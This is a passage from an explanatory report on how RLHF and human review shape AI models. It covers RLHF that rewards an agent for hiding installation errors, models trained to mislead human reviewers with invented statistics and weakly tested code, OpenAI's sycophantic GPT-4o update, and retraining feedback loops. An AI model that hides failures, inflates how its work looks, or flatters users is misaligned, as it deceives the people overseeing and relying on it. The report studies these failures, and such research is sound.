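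### Reviewers who see only part of the work

The people who judged the robot hand could not see enough to tell a real grasp from an apparent one. Reviewers of AI agents are often in a similar position, because an agent may run hundreds of commands and show reviewers only a log or a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) develops a theory of what RLHF does in this situation.

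In their model, the reviewer looks at the visible evidence, considers what might have happened, and judges the work by its expected value. RLHF therefore learns the apparent value of the work and trains the agent to maximise that. For any piece of work, the reviewer can be wrong in two ways:

overestimation = max(0, apparent value − actual value)

underestimation = max(0, actual value − apparent value)

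Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained agent with the best possible one. In deceptive inflation, the trained agent's work looks better to reviewers than the best agent's would, and they overestimate it more. In overjustification, reviewers underestimate the trained agent's work less than they would the best agent's, but the work is actually worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

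Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF favours a suboptimal agent over the best one, the favoured agent must show at least one of these failures, provided that what happened fully determines what the reviewer sees.

One of their examples involves an agent that installs software. It has already installed a graphics driver, which earns 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. If that works, the total is 11 points. If it fails and the log shows the error, the total is −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. If it hides a failure this way, the total is −5 because the user also dislikes the concealment, but the log is the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the driver.

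Suppose the installation works half the time. A reviewer who sees no message about CUDA thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure, and so values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 points.

| What the agent does | Actual value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

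RLHF selects the third row, although the second is best. When the agent hides its errors, the reviewer sees an apparent −2 instead of a −4. The open installation would look better only if the reviewer suspected a hidden failure more than five times out of six.

A very suspicious reviewer causes the opposite problem, called overjustification. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, and the reviewer is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. The best choice is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the reviewer values the resulting log at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5, and the reviewer values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to avoid a log that looks suspicious.

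A developer who knew what reviewers could see, and how they interpreted it, could try to correct for this. Lang and colleagues did so in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong action, and the correction led to the best action in three. It failed in the fourth, shown in the table, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The developer therefore can't infer from the reviewer's choices how much the reviewer dislikes the suppression.

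Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real reviewers don't calculate expected values over every possible history. Reviewers may also learn from experience that a missing message often means trouble. A perfectly rational reviewer who knew exactly how the agent behaved would judge it correctly on average, even with a poor view of each case, but a developer with reviewers like that would hardly need their labels.

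### An experiment with human reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training makes models harder for people to judge. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words). In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

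The reviewers for the reading task were 35 people from the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements, and none knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

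For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model against a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments, and another against a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because reviewers in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program.

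Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
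| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues summarise these results as increases of 24% and 18%, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, reviewers approved about 60% more wrong outputs in the first and third rows.

The reviewers put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, the model's wrong arguments contradicted themselves less, and many included invented statistics or selected quotations. Its wrong programs were harder to read but contained fewer of the slips that reviewers look for first. One passed every test its reviewer wrote, but only 27% of the benchmark's tests.

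As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. Correctness improved and false approvals rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the effect.

### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their method as standard practice and said that no part of it was meant to encourage misleading answers. Researchers associated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, later tried to build on the work and concluded that the method was not realistic. They inspected the published code and found two problems with the reading task.

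First, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. When the critics had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it rated most questions unanswerable from the shortened version. Second, the reward models received only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument. Without the passage, they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

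A model in this position can't earn more reward by reading more carefully. When the critics reproduced the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell slightly. Even the original model was only about 52% accurate, where guessing gives 50%.

The critics then reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, using a language model that could take in a whole passage. They also gave the passage to the reward model and had the language model argue before it answered. This time reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%.

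The rerun does not show which change mattered most. When the critics again left out the missing text but kept the new model and prompt, accuracy was much lower than with full passages, but it no longer fell as reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original fall.

The critics also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether reviewers would still accept more wrong answers from the corrected model. They did not rerun the other reading experiment or the programming experiment. They found that the code for the programming experiment cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

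Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do the same. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Earlier studies, they added, had also given judges less information than the model. The critics answered that judges in those studies had other help in checking an argument, and that the original paper did not mention the shortened inputs or the withheld passage as design choices. A table in the paper's appendix does list the inputs of the reward model trained on similar arguments, and the list omits the passage. Wen and colleagues now describe the experiment as a "model organism", a deliberately simplified case for studying a problem, but they stand by the claim that the deception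 was unintended.

Reviewers did accept far more of these particular models' wrong outputs after training, and the critics do not dispute that. But the experiment no longer supports the broader claim that RLHF has this effect when the model and the reward model have the information they need, and the 24-point increase is a poor guide to what a well-run project should expect. The experiment is better evidence for Lang and colleagues' theory, because the judge that gave the reward had access to the argument but not the facts. The programming result is similar and has held up better so far. Two easy tests show only part of what a program does, and many real developers rely on tests that are too easy.

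*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of its replies a perfect rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and true but misleading statements. These benchmark results measure misleading language, so they don't show how many more people believed something false.

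### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT, which millions of people use, has shown a similar failure. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

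Shapira and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models agreed with users' false beliefs, often more so after training on preferences. In their experiments, reward models commonly scored agreement higher than correction, and training then shifted models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones involving the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data, together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, OpenAI said it had "focused too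 much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release:

- Its standard test sets, including those for behaviour, generally gave good results. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, where a small group of users tried the new version, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They had no instruction to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

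OpenAI released the update because users responded positively, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether users liked the replies, partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just trained the model to earn those ratings. Users also rate a reply before they know the results of any impulsive decision it encouraged.

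The case is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI changed several things at once and reports no results from a version trained without the thumbs signal. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

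## Where does repeated retraining on reviewed outputs lead?

Developers rarely train a model only once. They train the next model on the reviewed outputs of the last one, release it and collect new reviews. This retraining loop may remove a few more mistakes in every round, or it may entrench them. The outcome depends mainly on how good people's decisions are at each level of model quality, which developers can't measure without ground truth.

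The number of rounds also matters. Most companies release a named model every few months, so ten rounds would take years, but Cursor's two-hour cycle for Tab means it could complete ten in less than a day.

### The curve and the 45-degree line

Sühr and colleagues describe the loop with a single curve. The horizontal axis shows the quality of a model, and the vertical axis shows the average quality of the decisions people make with that model's help. Both are measured against the ground truth. If m is the model's quality and h(m) the quality of the decisions, then:

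h(m) = m + δ

Here δ is what people add to the model's answers, and it is negative if they make them worse. Sühr and colleagues assume that the developer has enough data to copy the decisions perfectly, so the next model is exactly as good as the last round's decisions:

next m = h(m)

On a graph, this means going up from the model's quality to the curve, then across to the 45-degree line, where the two axes have equal values. That point gives the next model's quality. The next model is better where the curve is above the line, because people improve on the model, and worse where the curve is below it. At a stable point, where the curve meets the line, people's decisions are as good as the model's answers and further rounds change nothing.

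Sühr and colleagues prove that quality never falls from one round to the next if the curve is never below the line, and never rises if the curve is never above it. In both cases, the loop eventually reaches a stable point. Both proofs assume that quality has upper and lower limits and that changes below some minimum size don't count, so the loop can take only a limited number of steps. The selection assumption would guarantee that quality never falls and that the loop reaches a stable point, but not that the stable point is a good one.

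An example from earlier in this report gives a simple curve. The reviewers there accepted 95% of an AI's right answers and half of its wrong ones, and 80% of their replacements for wrong answers were right. If q is the share of the AI's answers that are right, the share of right labels is 0.95q + 0.4(1 − q). A model that starts at 50% produces labels that are 67.5% right, then 77.1%, then 82.4%, and the loop settles at 88.9%. A model that starts at 95% falls to the same level. In general:

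stable point = repair rate / (repair rate + spoiling rate)

The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that reviewers correct (0.4 here), and the spoiling rate is the share of right answers that they make wrong (0.05). If better models make more plausible mistakes and reviewers come to accept 75% of them, the repair rate drops to 0.2 and the stable point drops to 80%.

### More than one stable point

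A curve can cross the line several times. Suppose that people who work with a fairly good model learn from it and improve on it, while a fairly bad one confuses them. Between model qualities of 60% and 80%, let their decisions follow this line:

h(m) = 70 + 1.5(m − 70)

A model at exactly 70% stays there, but a slight push in either direction grows. Over four rounds of retraining, a model that starts at 72% rises to 73%, 74.5%, 76.8% and 80.1%, while one that starts at 68% falls to 67%, 65.5%, 63.3% and 59.9%. If the curve flattens beyond this range and meets the line again at 90% and 50%, two models that began four points apart will end up 40 points apart. The developer's usual test compares each new model with the latest labels, so if every model copied its labels perfectly, all of them would get full marks in both loops.

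Some retraining loops never settle. If people check a weak model carefully and a strong one carelessly, a model at 90% quality might lead to decisions at 80%, and a model at 80% to decisions at 90%. Quality would then alternate between the two forever, even if a model at 85% would stay there.

Retraining on reviewed outputs is part of a wider subject called performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the data they are later tested or trained on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the subject, treats human–AI collaboration as one of several cases in which many parties react to one another. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a stricter idea of stability, which requires retraining to return the same model rather than one of the same average quality. When a model strongly affects its own data, a stable model may not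 exist, or finding one may take an impractical amount of computing. A mixture, in which the developer picks one of several models at random, can still be stable.

### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem, a packing puzzle, to measure part of a real curve. They recruited participants in the United Kingdom through Prolific. Of the 1,408 who finished, they excluded 119 for reloading the page or using the browser's back button, which left 1,289.

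Each participant did a tutorial and two practice puzzles, then solved ten puzzles with a limit of three minutes each. The puzzles were like the earlier one with the lamp and the radio, but with 18 items. Heavier items were nearly always more valuable, which makes such puzzles hard because few items are obviously worth more for their weight. The score was the value packed as a percentage of the highest possible value, which a computer found for each puzzle. Packing items at random until the knapsack is full scores about 60%.

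Everyone who averaged at least 70% earned £2. Four groups worked without advice and received a bonus of 0p, 2p, 10p or 20p for each percentage point above 70. A perfect packer in the 20p group would have earned an extra £6. The group without a bonus averaged 89.7%, and the other three averaged between 88.6% and 90.0%, with no statistically significant differences.

The remaining participants could all earn the 10p bonus and took a short quiz to confirm that they understood it. One group of 117 received no advice and averaged 90.9%. Six other groups each saw solutions from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

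- With the weakest model, people averaged 89.4%. That is 17.5 points better than the advice but 1.5 points worse than people without any. The second difference could be due to chance, although in an analysis that allowed for time spent on each puzzle it was 1.3 points and statistically significant.
- With the strongest model, people averaged 92.6%. They improved on its advice by only about half a point, which could also be chance.

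Advice that was 20 points better therefore raised people's scores by 3.2 points. One reason is that people already did well without advice. Another is that some people submitted a solution worth less than the advice, even though the screen showed both values. As the models improved, people followed their advice more often, but those who departed from it were more likely to end up with a worse solution.

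Where the loop would settle depends partly on the measure used. Sühr and colleagues also counted how often people found the best possible solution. People without advice found it about 20% of the time. By this measure, people clearly improved on all six models, so the tested range contains no stable point.

### Running the loop on paper

Sühr and colleagues trained their six models on computer-generated optimal solutions rather than retraining them on participants' solutions, because collecting answers, retraining and recruiting again for every round would have cost too much. They later trained models on the participants' answers, and these models' scores covered a wide range that included the scores of the original six. But a model that copies people may make different mistakes from one that copies optimal solutions, and people may react differently to those mistakes even if the average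 score is the same.

With that caveat, a straight line through the two end points shows how the loop might run:

h(m) = 89.4 + 0.16(m − 72)

When the first model's solutions score 72%, the reviewed solutions score 89.4%. The next model reproduces those solutions, so it starts at 89.4%, and review raises the score to 92.2%. The third round gives 92.6%, and the loop settles near 92.7%. Almost all the improvement comes in the first two rounds. Sühr and colleagues connect all six points with straight segments and estimate the stable point at about 92%.

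If the line also held above the tested range, a company that started with a model at 98% would see quality fall to 93.6% once people turned the model's advice into solutions, and to about 92.7% a few rounds later. The experiment did not include advice that good, and people might follow it more closely.

In this puzzle, software could keep whichever solution is worth more, the participant's or the model's. Suppose the model's solution is worth 92% on every puzzle. People find one worth 97% on 30% of puzzles, submit one worth 87% on 20%, and accept the model's solution on the rest. Their average is 92.5%, but keeping the better solution every time gives 93.5%. When Sühr and colleagues applied this rule to their data, the whole curve moved up, and the gain was larger with better models. Under this rule, the loop could never decline, and it would stop only when people found no more improvements.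 The rule can't be applied to diagnoses, which have no values to add up.

This also assumes that each new model perfectly copies the solutions it learned from. Suppose each model is instead 95% as good as those solutions. On the straight line above, the models would settle at about 87% and people's solutions at about 92%. In every round, people would spend some of their work repairing what the copying had lost. A model can also be better than its labels if it averages out their random errors, which would raise the stable point.

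### When reviewers follow the model closely

Repeated retraining can correct a model's error even when reviewers stay close to its suggestions. Suppose the right figure is 100 and reviewers working alone would say 90, but when they see a suggestion, they move only a fifth of the way from it towards their own view. If the first model suggests 50, the labels in successive rounds are 58, 64.4 and 69.5, and they keep rising towards 90. Following the suggestion slows the correction but doesn't change where it ends. The teachers in Greece removed about half of a 3-point marking error. If they removed half of the remaining error in every round, less than 0.1 points would be left after five rounds.

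Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a more general version of this. A label has one part that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls the stable signal, and one part that does:

label = α × signal + β × model's prediction

If β is below 1 (it is 0.8 in the example), plain retraining settles in proportion to the signal. If β is above 1, predictions reinforce themselves and rise in every round. A video site might predict that people will watch a video for a long time and display it more prominently, which makes the prediction come true and raises the next one.

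Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can control even very strong feedback. With a penalty of size d, the rule becomes:

next prediction = (α × signal + β × prediction) / (1 + d)

With α = 0.2, β = 1.2 and d = 2.4, every prediction settles at about 9% of its signal. These values are far too small, but they are ranked correctly, and the developer can work out the right scale from two consecutive rounds.

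This is a good reason not to assume that every feedback loop ends badly. But a stable signal is only what remains without the model's influence, and it can still be wrong. In the first example, the signal is 90, which is the reviewers' own mistaken view, and the loop converges on it as reliably as it would on the true value.

### Choosing among generated outputs

In the knapsack experiment, people could build their own solutions. In many other loops, they only choose among the model's outputs, so they add no new answers. Midjourney, an image generator, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The public data set JourneyDB contains these enlarged pictures, and other developers can train on it.

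Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if a developer repeats this many times, training each new model only on the winners. They assume that people choose according to Bradley and Terry's formula, extended to any number of candidates. If r is how much reviewers like an answer, and they choose among many candidates, then each round changes the answer's probability as follows:

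new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r)

This is the previous section's RLHF formula with an optimisation pressure of 1. Ten rounds of choosing and copying have the same effect as RLHF with a pressure of 10. The developer needs no reward model and no record of the rejected answers, and may not realise that the loop is optimising anything.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are wrong, but reviewers like them 0.3 points more than the right ones because they are better written. This preference is mild, and in a direct comparison reviewers would pick the wrong answer 57% of the time. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by exp(0.3), or 1.35. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

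| Round | Many candidates | Two candidates | Many candidates, with half the training data from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 47% | 44% | 44% |
| 5 | 75% | 58% | 47% |
| 10 | 93% | 75% | 47% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 94% | 47% |

When reviewers choose between two candidates, the same damage takes roughly twice as many rounds, because many pairs contain two answers of the same kind. Ferbach and colleagues show that with K candidates, no answer's probability can grow more than K-fold in one round. Offering reviewers more options therefore gives each choice more influence, which helps if they prefer the right answers and does harm if they don't.

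If reviewers in the example instead liked right answers 0.3 points more than wrong ones, wrong answers would fall from 40% to about 13% after five rounds and to 3% after ten. Repeated retraining magnifies whatever reviewers favour, so even a small average preference for right answers would eventually remove most of the wrong ones. But reviewers would have to prefer right answers on each kind of question separately.

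### Loss of diversity

The loop also narrows the range of outputs, even when all of them are correct. Suppose a model explains a diagnosis in three equally accurate ways, each a third of the time, and reviewers score them 0, 0.2 and 0.4. After ten rounds, the model uses the highest-scoring explanation 87% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 2%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if this continues, only the outputs that reviewers score highest remain. The average of exp(r) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to how much it varies between outputs, and this improvement shrinks to nothing as the variation disappears.

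They tested this with a model that generates small pictures, first trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. In each round, the model produced 50,000 pictures, and a program standing in for human reviewers picked 2,500 for the next round of training. When the program favoured aeroplanes, the model was producing almost nothing but aeroplanes within ten rounds.

In a second test, closer to what happens by accident, the program favoured pictures that an image classifier could confidently place in any class, with no preference among classes. The classes still became more and more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some kinds of object than others. A developer who asked reviewers only for clear pictures could therefore lose some subjects even if nobody disliked them.

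Lost outputs are hard to recover because reviewers can't choose an answer they never see. A real training set is finite, so it can miss an unpopular answer entirely, although in the theory such an answer becomes very rare but never disappears. If an answer makes up 0.02% of a model's outputs, a random sample of 2,500 has about a 61% chance of missing it. Narrower output also makes reviewers less useful, because fewer pairs contain both a right and a wrong answer.

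### Mixing in reference data

Developers can limit the growth in wrong answers by adding the same reference data in every round. These data may be real examples made by people or outputs from the original model. In the last column of the table above, half of the training data come from the original model, and the share of wrong answers levels off at about 47%. With only a tenth from the original model, it levels off at about 80%.

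When a model is retrained on both real data and chosen outputs, it settles where their effects balance. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) still ends higher than it began, so the developer keeps some of the benefit of reviewers' choices. They also prove a limit on how far the model can drift. In their picture experiment, training on two-thirds real pictures and one-third chosen ones kept the ten classes roughly equal in number, while the model's pictures still shifted towards what the program favoured and then levelled off.

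Reference data limit wrong answers only to the extent that the data are correct. If the reference data are outputs from the original model, the share of wrong answers stays near its original 40%. If they were all right answers, wrong ones would disappear in the example as long as the reference share was above 26%. When wrong answers are rare, reviewers' choices multiply their share by 1.35 in each round, and mixing in the reference data multiplies it by one minus the reference share. At a reference share of 26%, these effects roughly cancel, since 0.74 × 1.35 is about 1. With a reference share of only 10%, wrong answers would still rise to 61%, even if all the reference data were right.

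### Reviewers who disagree

Ferbach and colleagues assumed that all reviewers like the same things. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, allow liking to vary between people and from one moment to the next. With many candidates, each round then multiplies an answer's probability by the average of exp(liking). Suppose everyone likes one answer by 1 point, while half of reviewers like another by 2 points and half dislike it by 1 point. The second answer has a lower average liking (0.5 points), but it takes over because its average of exp(liking) is 3.9, compared with 2.7 for the first.

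Zhao and colleagues also find that the result is fragile without reference data. If reviewers like two answers equally, both keep their original shares forever. If one gains an advantage of 0.01 points, it eventually replaces the other, though this would take hundreds of rounds. With K candidates, retraining is guaranteed to reach a single end point if reference data makes up more than 1 − 1/K of the training data. That means more than half for pairs and more than three-quarters for four candidates. Small changes in reviewers' tastes then shift the end point only slightly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller share may also work.

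Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about disagreement. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, they show that two groups with different favourites can keep both in the model's output without any reference data. In Zhao and colleagues' model, liking varies independently from one candidate to the next, as if a different person had judged each one, whereas here a member of one group sees all the candidates and picks the winner. A minority that makes a fifth of all choices therefore supplies a fifth of the training data, however rare its favourite has become, provided there are enough candidates for the favourite to appear among them.

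This protection has limits. Consider just two answers, A and B, and many candidates. A share s of reviewers likes A by g points more than B, and the rest like B by g points more than A. The share of A then settles at:

final share of A = (s(1 + exp(g)) − 1) / (exp(g) − 1)

If this is negative, A disappears. With g = 1, a 40% minority gets 28% of the output, and a minority below 27% gets none. With g = 0.3, even a 42% minority gets none. Each group's share of the output comes close to its share of the reviewers only when preferences are strong.

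Falahati and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. The tests again used programs in place of reviewers, and each group favoured one class of picture. The table converts the published entropy, a measure of variety, into an effective number of classes, which would be 10 if all ten classes were equally common.

| Simulated groups | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|
| One group | 1.0 |
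| Two groups, 30% and 70% | 1.0 |
| Two groups, 40% and 60% | 2.2 |
| Two groups, 50% each | 3.0 |
| Five groups, 20% each | 5.4 |

A stable 30–70 split between two classes would have given 1.8, so the smaller group's favourite must have almost vanished.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that, when the groups' favourites are far enough apart, the result is a fair bargain as the mathematician John Nash defined it, with each group weighted by its influence. This is attractive for matters of taste, but for matters of fact it means that a large enough group with a strong false belief can keep a wrong answer in the model's output indefinitely. A developer who recruits varied reviewers to preserve diversity still needs another way to remove errors.

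### Preferences that change

Reviewers may also come to like what a model keeps showing them. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) represent this by moving reviewers' preferences slightly towards the average of the model's latest output after each round. Without reference data, any output can then become permanently dominant if it starts with a large enough advantage. The model produces more of it and reviewers grow fonder of it, and each change reinforces the other in the next round. Two developers with the same method and similar reviewers could therefore end up with entirely different models because their models started out differently.

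In a test on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90% reference data, the shares of the ten classes stayed nearly equal under either initial preference.

The test provides little evidence about the effect of changing preferences. Users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so after 20 rounds about 82% of the weight was still on the original preference (0.99²⁰). Fixed preferences would have given nearly the same result. With the experiment's settings, the proof that reference data lead to a single end point would require fewer than one in ten billion training examples to be synthetic, whereas 10% worked well in practice. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the proof relies on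 worst-case figures.

Wei and colleagues' most practical result concerns which reference data to buy. They set a target of at least 8% for each of four classes that were expensive to collect. When they bought equal amounts of all ten classes, they missed the target with reference data as half of the training set and met it at 80%, at a cost of 65,600 units. Concentrating on the classes at risk let them meet it with reference data as about a third of the training set, at a cost of 44,043 units.

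There is some evidence that real people's judgements shift in this way. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which an AI trained on people's slightly biased judgements of faces exaggerated the bias, and new participants who saw its answers became more biased themselves. The experiment covered one round of this loop, and nobody knows whether further rounds would have continued the trend.

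### Loops with more than one participant

In practice, models also learn from one another's outputs. One company's chatbot may write examples that another company trains on, and a program that captions pictures may supply the data for one that draws them. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two such models. If each round includes enough real data, the pair settles at a single stable point. But using more human-chosen data for one model can leave that model less in line with its users' preferences in the long run, which can't happen in Ferbach and colleagues' single-model loop. The choices change the first model's outputs, those outputs change the second model, and training on the second model's outputs may then move the first away from what its users prefer. A developer who tested the first model after one round could see an improvement and miss the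 later decline.

The people who choose may also have different amounts of power. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), a model's owner selects outputs first and the public then selects from what is left, so the public can't bring back anything the owner has removed. Depending on how far their preferences overlap, the loop collapses onto what both like best, reaches a compromise that neither objects to, or refines the owner's favourites.

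Developers who use RLHF often also retrain the reward model on new judgements of the latest model's outputs. This should reduce over-optimisation, because reviewers see the strange new answers that the old reward model scored too highly, but Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that it can fail. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed and pushes the language model towards whatever currently scores well. The resulting outputs become the reward model's next training data and can reinforce the errors that produced them. In small simulations, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people valued, so that fitting the new data did not remove the error.

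Gauthier and colleagues' remedy is a penalty that adjusts the language model's training for how its outputs will change the reward model. It prevented the collapse in simulations and gave better results than standard training with a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. In the simulations, though, the reward model was trained on labels from a program with access to the true value of every output. The loop could go wrong even with these perfect labels, and the penalty cannot correct wrong labels.

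## Can AI assistance help reviewers choose correctly?

However often a developer retrains a model, the result depends on how well reviewers judge its outputs. A second AI system can help them in four ways, each of which replaces a hard task with an easier one:

- Source passages: the reviewer reads a few relevant paragraphs and decides whether they support the answer, instead of searching a long document.
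- Possible errors: the reviewer checks whether one particular flaw is real, instead of looking for flaws anywhere in the output.
- Debate: two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the reviewer only has to settle the points on which they disagree.
- Filtering: an AI system discards candidates that seem wrong, so the reviewer has fewer wrong answers to get through.

Each kind of help can also mislead reviewers. The passages may leave out the decisive sentence, the reported flaw may not exist, the better debater may be arguing for the wrong answer, and the filter may discard the right one.

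### Passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared two of these aids in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to check answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw only an AI's explanation of the answer.

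| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted (calculated from the two rows above) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

Both aids saved time, and the differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But people with explanations missed far more of the wrong answers, while accepting nearly all the right ones. Of the accepted answers a developer could train on, about 79% would be right with explanations, compared with 91% with passages and 89% with the full article. All three groups were about equally confident.

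The explanations were a harsh test because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes objected. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The result therefore shows what happens when people think an AI is checking an answer that it has been told to defend. An AI that tried to find errors might do better.

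The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

Jain and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested nine forms of assistance on fact-checking. They focused on 280 sentences that their AI assistant was unsure about. The assistant judged only 60.5% of these correctly, while majority votes of unaided people were correct on 71.3%. Showing raters the assistant's search results and selected quotations, without its verdict, still raised their individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. The gain came from sentences the assistant had judged correctly, and raters did no worse on the others.

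Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so there was no clear gain overall.

The most accurate arrangement used the AI's verdict wherever the AI was confident and had several people, who were shown quotations, vote on the 280 uncertain sentences. This gave 91.3% accuracy over all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. But in a later round, after the raters had gained practice, quotations made no significant difference, and showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy, so a developer would have to keep testing an aid as reviewers improve.

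Another way to help reviewers is to show them a shortlist instead of a single answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to 122 low-confidence questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the AI's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

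### Court files with cited evidence

An aid that gives a verdict can still improve review. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built one for courts in Los Angeles. A court issues a default judgment for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each debt case against more than a dozen requirements. In an audit of 188 court-approved cases, 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

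For each requirement, the assistant picks out relevant quotations from the case file, and a program discards any it can't find in the original. The assistant then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and links each remaining quotation to its page.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case, and the researchers compared 204 case reviews from each group. Research assistants had labelled every case three times, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. Averaged across requirements, students with the AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6.0%. They were also 25.9% faster.

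| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
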